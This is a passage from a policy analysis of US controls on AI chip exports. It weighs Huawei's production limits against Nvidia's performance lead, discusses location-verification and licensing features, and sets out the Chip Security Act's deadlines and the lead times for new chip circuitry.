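Even a modest improvement in Huawei's software could reduce leverage considerably. If it made every Ascend chip 20% more productive and Nvidia's software stayed the same, Blackwell's lead per dollar for running models would fall from about 1.35 to 1.13, and the largest tolerable burden would fall from 26% to 11%. Nvidia's software is improving too, so Huawei's would have to improve faster to have this effect.

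### Huawei already sells all it can make

The main reply to Huang is that Huawei has no spare chips for the customers Nvidia loses, because memory and manufacturing capacity limit how many it can make. If Chinese companies want 3 million Ascend chips and Huawei can make 1.5 million, a ban that raises demand to 4 million doesn't increase Huawei's sales.

Huawei's revenue forecast is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will grow by 88% in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, while Huawei expects its revenue to grow by 60%. Larger production could therefore account for all the extra revenue, though the forecast probably came before Huawei's latest price increase.

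Many of the chips a ban keeps out of China would have no domestic replacement. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. They equal about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. At first, a ban would therefore mostly leave Chinese companies with less computing power and only slightly increase their orders from Huawei.

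This reply is weaker on money than on output, because a company that cannot make more chips can still charge more for them. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60% and blamed a shortage of components. On the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, that increase would bring in an extra $2.4 billion to $3.8 billion, depending on whether its assumed price of $20,000 applies after the increase or before it. Some of this would go to Huawei's suppliers, who could use it to expand.

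The higher price also makes Huawei's chips worse value. If the price of the 950DT rose from $20,000 to $32,000, Nvidia's lead per dollar for running models would rise from 1.35 to about 2.2, and the largest tolerable burden would rise from 26% to 54%. So during a shortage, buyers who turn to Huawei increase Western leverage in the short term, though their money may help to reduce it later.

The reply hardly applies to software. Huawei can improve CANN without making more chips, and the improvements can reach chips that customers already own. Those improvements depend on who uses the chips and how hard they work on them. If DeepSeek could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted, Huawei might sell just as many Ascends to other companies but lose the help of some of China's best engineers.

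### When lost sales would begin to matter

As Huawei becomes able to make more chips, a sale Nvidia loses is more likely to become an extra sale for Huawei. Chinese memory makers should have made up much of their shortage by 2028, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's main limit to start shifting from memory to the weak performance of each chip. Research money and advice from customers could help Huawei improve that performance, but neither would give SMIC the lithography machines it lacks.

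Huawei will not have spare chips if demand grows as fast as its output. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse. The investment bank Morgan Stanley has forecast a Chinese AI chip market of $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Inc. Russia reports a later forecast from the bank of $96 billion for AI computing power. Either figure is more than five times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. If Huawei began to cut prices or take large orders from abroad, it would be a sign that its supply was catching up with demand.

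Foreign buyers could become important at that point. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint, told the Associated Press that Chinese chips could gain market share in regions such as Southeast Asia as capacity grows and prices become more competitive. A Malaysian cloud company that dislikes Nvidia's location software has almost no alternative supplier today, but it might have one by the end of the decade.

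Controls on chipmaking tools could postpone the erosion of the lead by making it harder for Huawei to serve the customers it gains from a ban on chip sales. One can therefore accept Huang's argument about chips and still support strict controls on tools. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the tool controls were crucial to America's lead, which he described as "not irreversible".

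### Bans and governance features

Nearly all the evidence for the objection comes from bans. A ban takes the Western chip off the market, so every buyer who obeys it has to find an alternative, whereas a governance feature leaves the chip on sale and drives away only those buyers for whom the feature's burden outweighs the chip's performance lead.

Suppose buyers' burdens are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and buyers can get as many Ascends as they want. With a lead of 3.4, a buyer tolerates a burden of up to 70%, so nobody leaves. With a lead of 1.35, about 48% of buyers leave, and with a lead of 1.1, about 82% do. If their orders help Huawei improve, the lead shrinks further and more buyers leave. Light features would therefore do little to wear away a large lead but could speed up the loss of a small one.

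Buyers who accept the features also keep paying Nvidia and writing software for CUDA. Huang's argument against bans could therefore also support governed chips, since both depend on keeping the world on American technology. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang both promoted Fleet Intelligence and repeated that American technology should be the basis of the world's AI infrastructure.

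The closest thing to evidence about features is China's reaction to the H20, but that chip had no location check, and Beijing had industrial reasons for keeping it out. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is no better a test, because it works through export licences, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They would be selling because they risk losing those tenants, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to a location check.

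A feature could still have some of a ban's effect if buyers took it as a warning that a ban might follow. Governments would probably react more strongly to such a warning than firms, because they can pay for an alternative years before anyone needs it.

### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

If China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, the bans are responsible for less of Huawei's progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to develop its own chip industry "one way or another". He expected this to take many years and thought American chips would only give China a boost in the meantime. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use those chips, so Amodei, like Huang, has an interest in the matter. Wang, the Counterpoint analyst, also thinks China's strategy will stay the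 same whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

China was investing in its own chip industry before the American controls on AI chips. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. Mueller notes that the third fund, launched in May 2024, has $47 billion, nearly four times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. China is also developing its own versions of tools that it can still buy. For example, the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a machine for hybrid bonding in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Fear of future controls may have been part of the reason.

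But Chinese companies had kept buying from Nvidia despite state funding for domestic chips. If Huang's figure is right, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market before the bans, years after the first fund began. The government already wanted companies to use Chinese chips, and the bans gave them a reason to do so. The bans probably won customers such as DeepSeek for Huawei sooner than subsidies would have.

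Lifting the bans would not easily undo this, since Beijing held back most of the H200s even after Washington approved their sale. That also counts against McGuire's view that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, unless Beijing was waiting for Blackwells.

Governments in Malaysia and the Gulf have no domestic rival to Nvidia to protect. If buyers there turned to Huawei, American conditions would be a much more likely cause than they are in China.

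## How long would governance features take, and is there a deadline?

Location checks that run in software could be required on exported American chips by the end of 2027, years before Huawei is likely to catch up. Features that need new circuitry would probably not reach buyers before 2029 or 2030, and chips with those features might not make up most of the stock until 2033. A deadline, if there is one, therefore matters mainly for features that need new circuitry.

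### Three lead times

Software features are the quickest to introduce because an owner can install them on a running server. In December 2024, CNAS listed country-level location verification among mechanisms that were "implementable immediately". Five months later, Representative Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Nvidia later released Fleet Intelligence only five months after announcing it, which supports their view.

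Changes to firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip, should take somewhat longer, though a year seems enough for both location checks and attestation. Published estimates cover the cost of these changes but not the timing. CSIS wrote in 2025 that location checks would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, which sit in known places and time a chip's replies. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. No such network existed at the time, and agreeing with other countries on where to put the servers may take longer than writing the firmware. Attestation should need less work because Nvidia's current chips already support it.

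New circuitry takes much longer. CSIS estimates that major design and manufacturing changes take two to three years from concept to validation. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, so a chipmaker would wait for the next generation to add a security feature rather than redo a finished design. The CSIS time estimate covers chip design in general, and a circuit meant to defeat a skilled attacker could need more testing than most.

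| Feature | What has to change | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Location software | Programs on the server | A few months |
| Firmware location checks and attestation | Firmware, plus landmark servers | Up to a year |
| Tamper-resistant checks and licences | The chip's circuits | Two to three years |

The features that would work against a determined smuggler take longer to develop, because CNAS thinks existing protections need significant hardening against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Firmware can fix some weaknesses, but not a flaw in the circuits that hold the key.

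### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The final text may differ, although Eastland reported in December that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three chip bills in the package.

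The table applies the deadlines in the June text to a bill that becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports to Congress on the methods it plans to use | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | One year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
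| Last date to require mechanisms from that review | Two more years | End of 2030 |

The original bill set shorter deadlines, allowing 180 days for the first mechanisms and one year for the review (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It also said that Commerce "shall" require suitable stronger mechanisms, where the later text says "may". But the dates are only upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

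Despite its reputation as a tracking bill, the Act would not necessarily make any chip report its location. Commerce could choose among several methods:

- On-site audits or inventories at the data centre.
- Periodic declarations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. (The bill calls these attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip.)
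- Location checks in which the chip exchanges timed messages with trusted servers.

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company with data centres abroad might be allowed to comply by declaration, while a neocloud in Malaysia might have to accept location checks. To use declarations, the American company would have to show that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

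Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out first. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company did much the same, so surprise visits would be better, but they would need staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Ten people could not also inspect many foreign data centres, so Commerce would probably rely mainly on companies' declarations and software.

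The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States. The requirement seems to cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exports or transfers them, though Commerce could still verify their location and ownership. The Act would therefore produce light features soon but would not by itself start work on new circuits.

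### The waiver for foreign competition

One clause in Huizenga's text deals with the loss of leverage. Each year, Commerce would have to assess how competitive foreign AI chips were with American ones. It could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips not subject to the requirements. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative analysis.

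The clause covers volume as well as quality, which is sensible because good foreign chips reduce leverage only slightly while they are scarce. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that Huawei will produce too few chips to justify a waiver before 2030. But the text does not define "sufficient volume", and chipmakers could request a waiver as soon as they lost a few large orders.

### Can the methods work?

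The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that its members could not support blanket mandates for unproven features on chips. It warned that rushing to require them could damage trust abroad in American chips.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. It also argues that trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law requires it, but oppose the deployment that would provide that proof.

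Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is some evidence that the bill's methods are feasible. According to Newsroom America, he said that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in describing the talks this way. A month earlier, Nvidia had avoided the question of whether it could track its chips. It told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of its chips was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, Infobae reports.

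Fleet Intelligence has since settled part of the dispute. Nvidia requires neoclouds to use the location software, so the company presumably considers it feasible. Such checks are still "untested" in one respect, because nobody has shown how often they catch an owner who is trying to cheat.

Some of the industry supports the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies wrote to congressional leaders in its favour in June 2026, arguing that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and more sales. If they are right, the features would help some buyers more than they burden them. Huizenga's text could make faster approvals possible, since it asks Commerce to recommend more flexible export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

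### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, like the MATCH Act, was close to passing as part of the defence bill but was not yet law. Eastland wrote on 4 December that Congress could release the package within days. The White House usually asks for its last changes while the House and Senate reconcile their versions, and the chip bills had survived that stage. Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed another chip measure from the previous year's defence bill.

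If the Act fails after all, its supporters can try again in a Congress that may be more favourable. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. But the bill has support from both parties, so the change of majority may matter more for stricter proposals.

### Foster's proposal for operating licences

Foster has announced one such proposal for 2027. Each advanced AI chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. According to Infobae, he wants to fill a gap in the Chip Security Act, which might help the authorities find a smuggled chip but would not let them disable it.

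His original plan, which he described to Reuters in May 2025, called for rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking requirement.

A chip that checks its licence only when it starts might keep running for months after the licence lapses. The offline licensing that CNAS describes avoids this because the licence runs out with use. Regular renewal would also force owners to install security updates, which would make the chip's other governance features harder to defeat. But requiring renewal would give the licensing authority continuing power over every buyer, so it would be a much heavier governance burden than a location check.

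A weak version could perhaps run in firmware, since some chipmakers already use licences to switch features on and off. A version that could withstand a smuggler with a laboratory would probably need new circuits. The Chip Security Act took 19 months to go from introduction to the final defence bill. If Foster introduced his bill in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, it would be close to passing in August 2028. With two to three years of design work after that, the first licensed chips would go on sale in the second half of 2030 or 2031.

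### A timeline for new silicon

If Congress or the chipmakers instead decide in mid-2027 to build a tamper-resistant feature into new chips, a lead time of two to three years means sales would begin between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The feature would have to go into a generation after Nvidia's Feynman, which is due in 2028.

The table estimates when governed chips would then make up half of the stock. The first estimate uses the assumptions of the earlier dilution example, in which chipmakers add 100 million H100-equivalents a year from 2028. The second assumes that the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. For comparison, the first column shows location software that becomes compulsory on all new chips in January 2028.

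| | Location software | New circuitry in two years | New circuitry in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed sales begin | January 2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Ungoverned stock at that point, with steady output | 91 million | 241 million | 341 million |
| Half of the stock governed, with steady output | Late 2028 | Late 2031 | Late 2033 |
| Half of the stock governed, with 2.5-fold growth | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2031 |

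The first column is too optimistic for the Chip Security Act, which would not cover chips in the United States. It could be too pessimistic for chips abroad, because owners can add location software to machines they already have.

Competition from Huawei is unlikely to hinder location software on this schedule, because Huawei's output in 2028 should still be only 1% or 2% of Nvidia's. Chips with new circuitry would go on sale around 2030, when the forecasts are much less certain. In Epoch AI's most favorable case for Huawei, the company would by then be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, perhaps enough to export in large numbers.

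The burden a buyer would tolerate in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Nvidia improves its chips. If Huawei is four years behind, an Nvidia chip would have 8.8 times the performance of Huawei's Ascend at Nvidia's recent pace, or 2.9 times if that pace had slowed to 30% a year throughout those four years. If an Ascend cost half as much as Nvidia's chip, a buyer would tolerate a burden of up to 77% at the recent pace and about 30% at the slower one. Even at the slower pace, a buyer who could spend only half of its budget on Ascends would tolerate 65%.

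### Which features have a deadline

If a governance feature reduces a chip's value to the buyer by a fraction b, the chip needs a performance lead of more than 1/(1 − b). Location software that reduces the value by 5% needs a lead of just over 1.05, so it could remain acceptable almost until parity. A licence that reduces it by 50%, mostly because buyers fear a cut-off, needs a lead of more than 2 and would arrive two or three years later than location software. The window is therefore closing faster for licences than for location checks. It may not close steadily, since Nvidia's lead could shrink in 2027 and grow again with Feynman.

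The rough deadline for the decision depends on when leverage runs out and how fast output grows. If leverage runs out at the start of 2032 and the aim is to have half of the stock governed by then, governed sales would have to begin by mid-2029, assuming steady output. The decision would then be due between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If leverage lasted until the start of 2035, the decision could wait until 2028 or even early 2029. With 2.5-fold growth in output, it could wait until spring 2028 or 2029 even if leverage ran out at the start of 2032.

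If output is steady, each year's delay in starting to sell governed chips postpones by two years the date when they make up half of the stock. The ungoverned stock grows by another year's output, and governed chips then need an extra year to match it. If output is growing rapidly, a year's delay postpones that date by only about one year. Half is an arbitrary target, though. A government that wanted to know about every large AI project would need a much higher share, while one that wanted to catch smugglers would care mainly about new exports.

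### The case for moving quickly

The most concrete reason to hurry is that ungoverned chips are accumulating, and nobody can add a circuit to them later. Once annual output reaches 100 million H100-equivalents, a year's delay adds more than twice the stock of ungoverned chips expected at the end of 2026.

Standards may also be easier to set while one side dominates the market. If Nvidia, AMD and Google all used the same format for location reports, cloud companies would build their systems around it, and a later supplier would have some reason to support it. Nvidia's CUDA software platform has lasted in a similar way, but developers stay with it because it helps them, and few buyers would insist that a Huawei chip report its location. A standard would probably outlast the lead only if it also gave customers something they wanted, such as faster export approvals or proof that nobody had tampered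 with their machines.

Rehman urges haste because, if AI becomes dangerous within a year or two, basic checks in December 2027 could come too late and stronger ones in 2030 almost certainly would. This argument depends on a forecast about AI, not on Huawei. But if AI does become dangerous that soon, no new circuit could arrive in time whatever Congress decided now, so a government would have to rely on software, inspections and the companies that own the largest data centres.

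### The case for waiting

A badly designed feature could do more harm than a late one. Critics cited by CSIS warn that a chip reporting to an outside server gives attackers another way in for spying or sabotage. CNAS favours governance features but also warns that rushed versions could force a choice between security and usability.

Opponents often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for officials to read private data. CSIS reports that European and Asian firms marketed their alternatives as more private, while American companies lost sales. The comparison fits a secret back door better than an open-source program that reports which country a chip is in, but buyers may not trust that the program is different. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, all friendly to the United States, have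 reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over fears of control through its software.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that who imposes a feature affects how buyers see it. According to the article, companies can have good commercial reasons for location verification, but a government mandate would probably raise doubts about the security and privacy of American technology. In the acceptance condition, a mandate could raise b without any change to the software.

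A serious flaw would do the same. Suppose a feature reduces a chip's value to buyers by 10%, and the discovery of a back door raises that loss to 30%. With a lead of 1.35, the ceiling is 26%, so buyers would accept the feature before the discovery and refuse it afterwards. Nvidia could fix a software flaw within weeks and perhaps win buyers back. A flaw in the circuits would stay in every chip already sold, and a corrected design would take years.

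Rushing is therefore least risky for software and most risky for circuits, which have the longest lead time. Chipmakers could reduce the conflict by starting design and attack testing now without committing to a sale date. CNAS recommends public funding for that research. CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, review the methods before any mandate. Reviewing them during the design work need not delay it much, but finishing the review first would add its full length to the two or three years.

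### What could close the window sooner

The US could lose its leverage for political reasons while Nvidia's lead is still large, because it can attach conditions only to chips it is able to offer. If the AI Overwatch Act passes in the same defence bill, Washington could not offer China Blackwell chips with governance features until mid-2028 or later, even if Beijing would accept them.

The United States has already missed one chance to test what Chinese buyers would accept. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Making location verification a condition of those approvals would have tested this directly.

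Other governments could also forbid the features. Some have laws that keep data inside the country or restrict what companies may send abroad, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how its rule would work in those countries. A country that banned location reports outright would raise the burden to 100% for every firm in its territory.

AI progress could also make governance features less useful by the time they are widespread. CNAS points out that chips and algorithms both improve, so a model with a given dangerous ability needs less hardware each year. If the computing power required fell by half every year, a project that needed 100,000 H100s in 2027 would need about 12,500 in 2030. Many more owners of older chips without the features could then carry it out. Even if most chips had the features by that time, the projects that mattered might still run on older ones.

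### What could replace leverage at parity

Once Chinese chips are as good as Western ones and easy to buy, the United States could no longer use access to its chips to impose conditions. It might instead offer to let China verify American chips if China allowed the same. Let v be the value that a government places on checking its rival's chips, in the same units as L. It accepts when

(1 − b) × L + v > 1

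At parity L is 1, so the condition becomes v > b, which means each government has to value what it learns about the other more than it dislikes being checked. Parity might even make an agreement easier, because neither side would be asking the other to give up a lead.

The practical obstacles are considerable. Huawei's chips would need attestation keys that American experts could trust, and Nvidia's would need keys that Chinese experts could trust. Landmark servers would have to be near data centres in both countries. Each side would also need to know how many chips the other had made to tell whether any were hidden. Counting would be easier because few factories make advanced chips, but the count would leave out tens of millions of older chips.

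American lawmakers are not preparing for such an agreement. Rehman suggests that the Commerce Department's record of exported chips, which the bill makes optional, could later help verify a treaty. But the record would cover only chips sent abroad, and the June text exempts chips in American data centres, which China would presumably want to check first. Aarne and Petrie's device, which has one security processor from each bloc, would ease the mistrust, but it needs new hardware, so the first compliant chips might not go on sale until years after the two governments agreed.
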